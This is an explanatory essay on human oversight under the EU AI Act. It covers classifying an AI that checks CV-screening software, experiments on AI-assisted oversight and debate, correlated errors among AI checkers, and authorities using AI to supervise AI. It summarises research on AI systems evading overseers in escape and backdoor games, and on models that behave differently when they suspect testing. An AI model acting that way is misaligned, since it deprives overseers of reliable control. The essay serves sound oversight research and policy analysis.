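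### When several AIs count as one system

The overseeing AI in the CV example is not a safety component. A wrongful rejection can deprive someone of a job, but the definition covers only risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Another rule in the draft guidelines does apply to hiring software.

When deciding whether several AI systems are high-risk, the European Commission says "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system" if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless on their own. The rule also covers agentic AI systems that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

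The screening software and the overseeing AI fit this description. When the screening software rejects an applicant, the overseeing AI determines whether the rejection goes to a recruiter or takes effect without review. Together, their outputs clearly influence what happens to the applicant.

Treating the overseeing AI and the AI it checks as one system avoids an endless chain of overseers. The recruiters then oversee the whole system, including the overseeing AI and any third AI added to check what it passes. However many AIs the employer adds, they form one high-risk system that people must be able to oversee.

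However, that system becomes harder to understand. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand its capacities and limitations, which now include how the two AIs interact. Suppose both AIs misread two-column CVs. The screening software misses a qualified applicant's degree and rejects her, and the overseeing AI misses the degree too and passes the rejection. A recruiter who knows only that the overseeing AI catches 90% of faults would be wrongly reassured by that pass. Automation bias can thus affect how people treat cases an AI has not flagged, as well as its explicit recommendations.

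Stopping the system also becomes more complicated. If a recruiter switches off the overseeing AI while the screening software keeps running, all 100 faulty outputs a day take effect instead of ten. The stop procedure therefore has to cover both AIs, for example by holding every rejection until the overseeing AI is running again.

Recruiters probably don't have to understand the inner workings of several AI systems. Article 14 concerns the limitations of the system as a whole, so it may often be enough to know how often the combination fails and on which kinds of CV. But if the combined failure rate suddenly rises, someone has to be able to find out which AI has changed. This would be very difficult if the employer kept only the final result of each check.

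The draft rule covers only classification. The Commission does not say that an employer can comply with Article 14 by arranging oversight once for the whole combination. That is a natural inference, because Article 14 applies to "high-risk AI systems" and the Commission classifies the combination as a single high-risk system. The inference is weaker if the two AIs come from different suppliers, each with its own instructions for use. Article 25 would then help determine who counts as the provider of the combination.

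The employer can't avoid the classification by promising that recruiters will make the final decisions. For the uses in Annex III, the European Commission considers that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose. At most, such involvement can help show that the AI performs only a limited task and qualifies for an exemption.

### Can an overseeing AI be exempt?

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm. It does not apply to safety components of products, so the lift manufacturer could not rely on it. If an overseeing AI in hiring were exempt, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to it, but they would still apply to the screening software.

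The provider assesses whether its system meets one of four conditions. It must document the assessment and register the system, and a market surveillance authority can overrule the assessment. The European Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The table applies the Commission's explanations to an AI that checks another AI.

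| Condition in Article 6(3) | Could an AI that checks AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Sometimes, for example if it only confirms a professional licence in an official register |
| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | No, if software produced the result |
| (c) It detects decision-making patterns or deviations from them | Probably not, if no person made the original assessment |
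| (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Rarely, because oversight usually comes after the assessment |

Point (c) is the most promising because it describes something close to oversight. It covers AI intended to detect decision-making patterns or deviations from earlier ones, as long as the AI is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. The standard example is an AI that checks a teacher's grading for inconsistencies.

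The European Commission derives three limits from this wording. A person must already have completed the assessment. The AI may only compare that assessment with earlier decisions, and may not work out criteria from them and propose a new one. If the comparison might change the result, a person must review the case properly, considering the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the AI's output. The tool must give information about the discrepancy, because flagging it alone would not allow a proper review.

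One could argue from the text that point (c) also covers AI that checks AI. Its opening words refer to "decision-making patterns" without specifying who made the decisions. If software rejected the applicant, the overseeing AI could not breach the restriction on replacing or influencing a human assessment, because there was none.

The argument against is stronger. The phrase "the previously completed human assessment" implies that a person has assessed the case, and the Commission treats completion of that assessment as a requirement. This reading also explains the exemption, because an AI that looks for inconsistencies in a case a person has already assessed adds a check to human work. When software made the original decision, there may be no human work to add to, and the overseeing AI may be the only check protecting the applicant from a faulty output.

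This interpretation might make an audit high-risk merely because it examines decisions made by software instead of people. One of the Commission's examples is an AI that audits past hiring decisions for bias or inconsistency, using anonymised data and playing no part in current recruitment. The Commission considers this a recruitment use under Annex III but exempts it under point (c) because it examines completed human assessments. If the employer ran the same audit on its screening software's decisions, point (c) would probably not apply, even though the audit would be no more dangerous to applicants.

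The Commission's draft guidelines exclude from the high-risk category components that are genuinely separable, enter service independently and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose. A monthly report on whether the screening software's rejection rates are drifting could qualify for this exclusion if it doesn't change any applicant's result. This seems the better outcome, since the Act would otherwise discourage employers from auditing their software. The final guidelines could settle the question by adding an example.

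Many real cases will fall in between, with recruiters making decisions based on AI scores. Suppose an AI compares the recruiters' decisions on the 288 flagged cases with their past decisions and reports inconsistencies to a senior recruiter, who reviews the full file. Point (c) could cover that tool if the recruiters assessed the cases themselves rather than simply clicking through the recommendations.

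Even then, none of the four exemptions applies if the tool carries out profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. The European Commission gives the example of an AI that looks for deviations from earlier recruitment decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. Point (c) might otherwise have exempted it, but the profiling makes it high-risk. The provider also can't rely on an exemption if the tool forms part of a combination that materially influences individual decisions.

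### What this means for the CV checker

The overseeing AI in the running example has no realistic exemption. It reads each CV to check whether the screening software's output looks wrong, and it can't judge whether a rejection was mistaken without assessing how well the applicant fits the job. That makes it an AI that evaluates candidates, which is a high-risk use even without the rule on combined systems. It also profiles applicants, so the exemption in Article 6(3) doesn't apply.

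A more limited tool that only checked whether a licence number appeared in an official register might have a better chance of avoiding high-risk classification, because it could count as performing a narrow procedural task. It would still need to be separate from the screening process. If its result determined which rejections recruiters saw, the rule on combined systems would probably make it part of the high-risk system.

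A supplier may not be able to avoid the issue by selling a general tool for checking any AI's outputs. The European Commission looks at the instructions, contracts and sales materials together. If they present the tool as suitable for a broad range of uses without consistently excluding high-risk ones, the Commission treats the high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales presentation showed the tool checking CVs.

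From 2 December 2027, an employer using this overseeing AI will therefore need people who can oversee it, unless the transitional rules for older systems apply. The recruiters who handle the flagged cases can also do this.

If the recruiters also checked the overseeing AI by reviewing a random sample of 200 passed outputs a day, their daily workload would rise from 24 hours to about 41, which would take just over five full-time recruiters instead of three.

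## Does oversight work better when AI helps or checks other AI?

AI can help people oversee other AI better, but much depends on what it shows them. In two of the larger experiments, people who saw an AI's verdicts or suggested answers became worse at noticing when the AI was wrong. Adding a second AI checker helps less than you would expect from its accuracy, because AI models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

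This question matters legally because the Act requires that people can oversee a system effectively. It also matters for the CV example, because the figures so far leave out the recruiters' own mistakes. None of the experiments below tested an arrangement set up under the Act, and only one used CVs. In most of them, paid members of the public judged answers that the researchers had already marked as right or wrong. That makes mistakes easy to count, but professional recruiters might do better than these participants, or worse when tired.

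### How well people oversee AI without help

In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. As Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humanwashing*, he concluded that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that decisions improve as a result. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid blame for the results by pointing to the official who reviews its outputs.

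Green mostly objects that evidence is missing, which doesn't prove that oversight can't work. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier experiments, came closer to measuring whether it does. Wilson and colleagues report that it covered more than a hundred peer-reviewed studies comparing people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

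That is a demanding benchmark. If an AI is right 90% of the time, people are right 70% of the time and the two together are right 85% of the time, the combination fails the test even though the people have improved by 15 points. An employer that must have recruiters oversee its software will care more about that improvement than about whether the combination beats the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people with AI improved performance where the people were better than the AI to begin with, but worsened it where the AI was better, presumably because people overrode correct outputs more often than incorrect ones. This result is more awkward for oversight laws, because recruiters overseeing very accurate software could lower its accuracy, even though they are the only people who can stop it when it fails badly.

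People can also make the opposite mistake and accept too much. Laux and Ruschemeier cite evidence of automation bias in medicine, the military, personnel selection, national security and public administration. Researchers had documented it in aviation long before language models existed. Psychologists often attribute it to lapses of attention, but the design of the technology and the social setting also contribute. Even a recruiter who knows about automation bias may accept the software's score at the end of the day with 40 files left to review.

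### Showing people the evidence or the verdict

OpenAI made an early attempt at AI-assisted checking in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that critiqued code written by other models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. OpenAI also found that a critic that reported more of the real problems reported more imaginary ones too. The overseeing AI in the CV example has the same difficulty with false alarms.

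Jain and colleagues' study at Google DeepMind is the most encouraging experiment on AI-assisted oversight. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

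The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people were right on 75.1%. A majority vote among several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

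The researchers then tested nine forms of AI help on the uncertain sentences. Only one significantly improved people's accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%, and it was among the simplest. It showed people the AI's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning, verdict or confidence.

When the AI's verdict was correct, people who saw only the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86%. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw only the evidence did no worse than people without help, but those who also saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse. The gains and losses from adding the reasoning and verdict roughly cancelled out. The combined system, which used evidence-only help and several raters per sentence, reached 91.3% accuracy.

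Participants over-relied on the AI even though they had been told in several places that its information could mislead them and its verdict might be wrong. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubt about whether awareness of automation bias is enough. Changing what people saw worked better than warning them, at least in this experiment.

The benefit didn't last. By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence-only help no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An employer that tested a checking tool on newly hired recruiters would have to test it again a year later.

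For the CV example, the study suggests showing a recruiter the licence on page two of the CV next to the job requirement, without a label saying that the rejection is 87% likely to be wrong. That won't remove the problem entirely, because the flag itself reveals the overseeing AI's verdict. DeepMind's raters received sentences because the AI was unsure, whereas the recruiters receive cases because the overseeing AI thinks the output is faulty. The employer could hide the verdict by mixing the 288 flagged cases with randomly chosen ones and not telling recruiters which are which. Recruiters would have more files to read, but would have to judge each one on its contents.

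### Better scores and fewer corrections

Two projects in 2026 tried to extend the DeepMind result beyond fact-checking, with much less success. Rishub Jain, a joint first author of the DeepMind study, led both, so a rival team with different methods can't explain the weaker results.

The first of these projects, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used 1,886 items ranging from science questions to spotting deception. After the exclusion of one set that was too easy for the AI, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two according to their confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

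Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But they improved by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct and did not improve significantly where it was wrong. They were mostly adopting good answers, which helps with answering questions but is less useful for catching the AI's mistakes.

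In another method, the AI split each item into smaller questions and gave people the ones it was unsure of. This helped with some research and reading tasks but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI's questions covered what a conversation was about, but not whether someone in it was being deceptive.

The second project was about twice as large and is closer to oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive conversations and dangerous plans by AI agents. Committees of three people working without help were right 62.5% of the time, and one of the AI models was right 65.3% of the time. The committees and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

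Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help, based on those in the earlier project. One offered up to three possible answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence to discourage people from simply deferring to it. The other broke the task into parts and filled in those the AI was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, but where people were right shifted a lot.

| Committee accuracy | Without help | With help |
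|---|---|---|
| All items, several suggested answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, task split into parts | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong, several suggested answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items the AI got wrong, task split into parts | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe agent plans, several suggested answers | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| Unsafe agent plans, task split into parts | 89.7% | 84.9% |

People improved by 7.3 and 11.5 points on items the AI got right, but lost around 15 points on items it got wrong, where an overseer is most needed. Perhaps the most worrying result is that committees missed about 10% of unsafe plans without help and about 19% with several suggested answers.

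Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so something other than the help may account for part of the difference. On two sets of questions, the benchmark AI could search the web but the assistants could not, which may have contributed to a 26-point fall in accuracy on one of those sets. Still, both methods and two different AI models showed the same pattern, and it matches what happened at DeepMind when people saw the AI's verdicts.

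Shi and colleagues tried choosing between human and AI answers after the fact, across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the rule that turned out best for each combination, the chosen answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

A supplier could truthfully advertise that its tool makes recruiters more accurate, even if it also makes them worse at catching its mistakes. The employer would need to know how often recruiters are right when the tool is wrong, which is hard to measure in ordinary use because there are no known correct answers to compare against. Laux and Ruschemeier see the same obstacle to enforcing the law, since it is difficult to prove that automation bias changed a decision without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

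### Letting two AIs argue

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who can't spot a false claim alone will spot it once the other system points it out. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people and 121 claims about COVID-19. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, played both the debaters and the single adviser. Across 448 sessions of each kind, participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with the single adviser.

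The adviser changed the judge's answer about 75% of the time when it was right and the judge was wrong, and about half the time when it was wrong and the judge was right. It also made some judges more confident without making them more accurate. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose about twice as much with the adviser as with a debate.

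A newer study reached a similar result with a stronger model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Across five experiments, 507 people took part, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser again made no significant difference.

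An accuracy of 57.6% is too low for an employer to rely on, since a coin toss would score 50%. Carro and colleagues got better results by combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones. With this method, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves before voting did not improve accuracy further. Judgements that people made with a confidence of 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements in that analysis.

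DeepMind's fact-checkers, however, got no benefit from debate. One of the nine forms of help showed them two AI analyses that argued for opposite verdicts. It caused no over-reliance, but people did no better than they did without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence. This is probably because the fact-checkers could search the web themselves. Earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information the judge can't see.

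If so, a debate over an ordinary rejection would probably add little, because the recruiter can read the CV. It might help more when the dispute is about whether a foreign diploma is equivalent to a local one, which a recruiter may have no quick way to check.

### How recursive oversight is supposed to work

In most experiments so far, people judged one AI with the help of another. Recursive oversight adds layers in which people or a further AI check the helper too. Researchers developed the main methods to train AI systems that people can't evaluate unaided, but the same reasoning applies to overseeing products in use.

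Critique is the simplest method. One AI produces an answer, another lists what may be wrong with it, and a person uses the list to judge the answer. If the person can't tell whether an objection is sound, a third AI can criticise the critique. Each layer should leave the person with a narrower question. For example, instead of judging whether the whole rejection was fair, the person might only have to check whether a certain licence appears on page two.

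Debate turns this into a contest in which each side tries to win by attacking the weakest point in the other's case. The judge only has to settle the points they still dispute. The method assumes that sustaining a lie under attack is harder than exposing one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge is a weaker AI that is given a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, and helps decide what the stronger model is rewarded for.

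Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds up in stages. Applied to hiring, it might go like this:

1. People rate summaries of single CVs. Their ratings train a reward model, an AI that predicts what people would approve of, and the reward model then trains an assistant to write good summaries.
2. People use that assistant to judge a harder task, such as ranking 50 applicants, which they couldn't assess properly alone. The new ratings train another reward model and a more capable assistant.
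3. People use the more capable assistant to judge something harder still, such as whether a year of hiring decisions treated applicants consistently.

This approach is attractive because people never have to judge anything far beyond what their current assistant lets them understand. But a flaw in the first assistant, such as regularly leaving career breaks out of its summaries, could affect every later stage.

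In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well such a chain works. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to evade it. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about one game in 11.

For each game, Engels and colleagues estimated how a model's skill as Guard and as Houdini rises with its general ability. They then calculated the chance that nested oversight succeeds. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the strongest model. The table shows the results when the strongest model is 400 points of general ability above the first overseer.

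| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate by a wide margin only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Its rate is just 1.7 points better than guessing, which is close to no oversight at all. Success rates fall further as the gap widens, and debate's approaches 50%.

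Adding oversight steps does not always help. In games where the overseer's skill rises faster with general ability than the evader's, several small steps work better than one large one. Where the evader has the advantage at equal ability, a single step seems best, since every extra step is another chance to fail.

These percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains by multiplying the chances of success, which assumes that the steps are independent. The models were also told to play a role, and a model that says in a story that it would trick a scientist may not be able to do it.

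In nested oversight every link must work, so each added link makes failure more likely. Three links that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 73% of the time. In the CV example, by contrast, a further AI rechecks what the overseeing AI let through, so it can only reduce the number of missed faults. How much it reduces them depends on whether the two checkers miss the same faults.

### When two AI checkers miss the same faults

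Suppose the employer adds a second overseeing AI that, like the first, misses 10% of faults. If the two AIs' misses are independent, only about one of the day's 100 faults gets past both.

If the checkers' misses are correlated, more faults get through. For two checkers that each miss a share *p* of the faults, the share that both miss is *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. With *p* at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055 of the faults, or 5.5 out of 100. The second checker still catches 90% of all faults, but only 45% of those that the first one missed.

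If false alarms were correlated to the same degree, the second AI would also send recruiters about 100 extra cases a day instead of 203. It could still be worth having, since it would provide about half the benefit for half the extra human work. The main risk is that the employer assumes the two AIs' errors are independent and believes one fault a day gets through when the true figure is five or six.

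Measured correlations suggest that 0.5 is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between an Anthropic model and a Google model on their safety tasks, and 0.41 between a model and people working without AI help.

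The next table applies these correlations to two checkers that each miss 10% of faults. It is only an illustration, because none of the correlations comes from checking CVs.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Faults missed per day | Per year of 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed independence | 1.0 | 250 |
| 0.41 | People and an AI model, Shi and colleagues | 4.7 | about 1,170 |
| 0.50 | The worked example | 5.5 | 1,375 |
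| 0.56 | Three leading AI models, Hossain and colleagues | 6.0 | 1,510 |
| 0.60 | An Anthropic and a Google model, Shi and colleagues | 6.4 | 1,600 |
| 1 | The same checker twice | 10.0 | 2,500 |

Buying the second checker from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between those of Google's own. The average correlation between leading models and small open-weight models was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. If one of them served as the second checker and missed 34% of faults, only 4.4 faults a day would get past both checkers, fewer than with a second leading model. But if it also wrongly flagged 34% of the sound outputs, recruiters would have more than 3,000 extra cases to read every day.

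The one experiment with CVs had a similar result. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions and compared some of the scores with people's. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.65, even for models from different companies. This figure is probably too high, because an odd score from a person makes every model appear to err in the same direction. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

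Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so as models improve, they make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. When one model graded another, it tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. An employer whose screening software and overseeing AI run on related models should therefore check the 90% catch rate against that software's actual faults rather than taking it from a general accuracy score.

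Large panels of AI judges run into the same limit. Hossain and colleagues calculate the effective number of judges as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. They made ten judges by giving each of five small models two different sets of instructions. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models provided about as much as 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

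A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the shared wrong answer often won the vote.

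Discussion between AI judges doesn't reliably fix this. Carro and colleagues formed panels of AI judges and instructed some members to start from false beliefs. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Members in the minority tended to give way, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which didn't have to agree, so variety seems to help when the judges can exchange arguments.

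Debate had equally uneven effects on AI judges working alone. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An employer can't assume that a method that helps recruiters will also work when an AI judges in their place.

A recruiter working without AI help is therefore a valuable second checker, even if no more accurate than a second AI, because the recruiter's mistakes overlap less with the first AI's. AI help can reduce that advantage by leading people to repeat the AI's errors. Shi and colleagues suggest having people record a judgement before they see the AI's advice, but did not test this.

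### Judgements without an answer key

All of these experiments scored people and models against known answers. Oversight often involves questions on which experts disagree, and AI judges seem to be weaker on those. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the third scored below it.

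With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be 10 points off by chance, so the rerun doesn't prove that newer models are worse at this. But it shows no sign of improvement, even though models got much better at problems with checkable answers over the same period. In the CV example, this suggests trusting an overseeing AI more on whether the software misread a degree than on whether an army career is good preparation for running a warehouse.

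Test scores may also be becoming a less reliable guide to how models behave in use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a new model usually considered whether it was being tested. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could look easier to oversee in tests than it would be in use.

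## May public authorities use AI to supervise AI?

Public authorities may use AI to gather information about AI systems and to help assess them, but letting AI issue binding decisions would usually be legally risky. The AI Act doesn't expressly prohibit any of these uses. The limits come mainly from the duty to give reasons, the right of the company concerned to be heard, and national rules on when authorities may automate official acts.

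Articles 14 and 26 probably don't determine whether an authority may use AI to supervise AI. They apply to the authority's own tools only if those tools are high-risk, and software for inspecting companies' products doesn't obviously serve any of the uses in Annex III. An authority might therefore not have to meet the human oversight duties that it enforces against employers.

Suppose rejected applicants complain about the CV screening software and a market surveillance authority investigates. The authority has to obtain the logs and technical documents, then assess whether the software meets the Act's requirements. If it doesn't meet them, the authority has to decide what to order the software company to do.

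AI would help most with the logs. At 10,000 outputs per working day, six months of logs cover about 1.25 million outputs. One inspector who spent five minutes on each would need about 52 years. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would take about two weeks to read and would be enough to estimate the overall fault rate, measuring a 1% rate to within roughly 0.6 percentage points. But if only 2% of applicants hold a foreign diploma, the sample would contain about 20 of them, too few to show whether the software treats them unfairly. An AI could search all 1.25 million outputs and pick out those for applicants with foreign diplomas, which people could then examine.

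### Staff and powers under the AI Act

Article 70, as published on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, requires member states to give their authorities enough permanently available staff. Together, the staff must have an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and several other subjects. Member states must also provide adequate technical resources and infrastructure, and reassess the authorities' needs every year. AI tools could be part of those resources, but a government couldn't count them as staff. The article doesn't set a minimum number of staff or specify which tasks they must perform themselves.

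Most of the investigative powers come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on checking products, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. An authority can demand documents and data, inspect premises without warning, and take samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. It may also use any "finding" or "information" as evidence, whatever the format. This wording seems broad enough to include an AI's analysis of logs, although it doesn't determine how much weight the analysis deserves.

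The AI Act adds powers that suit automated work. Under Article 74, as published on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, authorities may carry out inspections and examine samples remotely. Providers of high-risk systems must give authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, where appropriate through a programming interface. Authorities may get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have first exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. An AI that ran thousands of test CVs through the software could help an authority meet the second condition.

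None of these provisions expressly requires a natural person to assess whether an AI system complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the market surveillance authority, as an institution, is responsible for evaluating a system that appears to present a risk. Krzysztof Wojdyło points out in *In Principle* that this power, read literally, covers any AI system, including those that aren't high-risk.

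The closest thing to a requirement for human assessors applies to a different kind of authority, the notifying authorities that approve and monitor the outside bodies that assess products. According to the European Commission's *Article 28* page, "competent persons" must decide whether to approve such a body, and they must be different from those who assessed it. This wording implies that people do both jobs. But the rule exists to prevent conflicts of interest, and its drafters were probably not thinking about AI. That weakens the argument that legislators would have written the same for market surveillance authorities if they had wanted people to make every assessment.

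The AI Office's new enforcement powers also refer to people. *Article 75a*, which the Digital Omnibus added and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, empowers "officials" to enter premises, examine records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. The office may appoint outside experts and auditors, and may recover its enforcement costs, including the cost of "human and technical resources", from a company that broke the rules. People must therefore carry out the inspection, but they could use AI to read the material they collect.

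### How the AI Office may test models

The AI Office also supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model to judge the provider's compliance when other information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It may request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

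The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what access the Commission can require. Access can extend to the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, and to the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can require all the access that the provider's own employees have. It can also specify a minimum speed and how many requests the model must handle in a given time. Officials typing in questions by hand would have little need for such minimums, so the drafters evidently expected automated testing.

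Automated testing doesn't have to involve a second AI. A script can send a model 50,000 prompts and compare the answers with a list. Open-ended behaviour is harder to score, so the AI Office might want another model to judge those answers. The implementing regulation neither permits nor forbids this. It requires independent experts to declare their interests but has no equivalent rule for the software they use.

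### Reasons and the right to be heard

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people and companies a right to good administration. An EU institution must hear them before taking an individual measure that would adversely affect them, give them access to their file, and state the reasons for its decisions. The article binds the Commission's AI Office. National authorities owe similar duties under general principles of EU law, and Regulation 2019/1020 spells out several of them.

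Under that regulation, any measure, decision or order must state "the exact grounds on which it is based". Suppose the authority's AI finds that the screening software missed the degrees of 400 applicants who used two-column CVs. The authority can list the files, have people check them and state the fault as its ground, even though an AI found it. If the AI instead gave only an 82% probability of non-compliance, the authority would have nothing to state that the software company could check or dispute.

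A language model could also write the reasons, probably fluently, but they are less useful if they don't reflect what led to the decision. It is safer for an official to decide on grounds he or she has checked and to use AI only for drafting.

The authority must ordinarily give the company at least 10 working days to respond before acting. This weakens the argument that only AI can decide quickly enough, because the authority has to wait that long anyway. In urgent cases it may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. An AI that could order dangerous software offline outside working hours would fit this exception best. The authority would still need to state exact grounds for the order, and a review by the same AI would offer little protection.

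When a provider of a general-purpose model faces a fine, the implementing regulation allows at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, plus annexes containing evidence. The page limit could become unfair if AI makes accusations easy to produce, because a provider facing 400 separate findings would have, on average, an eighth of a page to answer each one.

The Commission must disclose every document that it mentions in its preliminary findings, apart from confidential passages, but the right of access doesn't extend to its internal documents. It would therefore have to give the provider any AI analysis that it cites there. But if officials used AI only to choose which 500 of 100,000 documents to read, the provider might never learn how the tool selected them, even though the unread documents could include some that helped the provider.

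Gathering information can also involve making decisions. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can gather information by simple request, which a company may decline, or by a binding decision. An AI that uses the second route is already making decisions with legal consequences, even if it does so only to gather information.

The table applies these rules to the investigation of the screening software. The entries are inferences from the provisions, because no court has ruled on the question.

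| What the authority does | May AI assist? | May AI act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the logs for possible faults | Yes | Probably, if the authority has obtained the data lawfully and keeps it confidential |
| Assesses whether the software complies | Yes, if people can check the basis of its findings | Doubtful, although no provision expressly requires a person |
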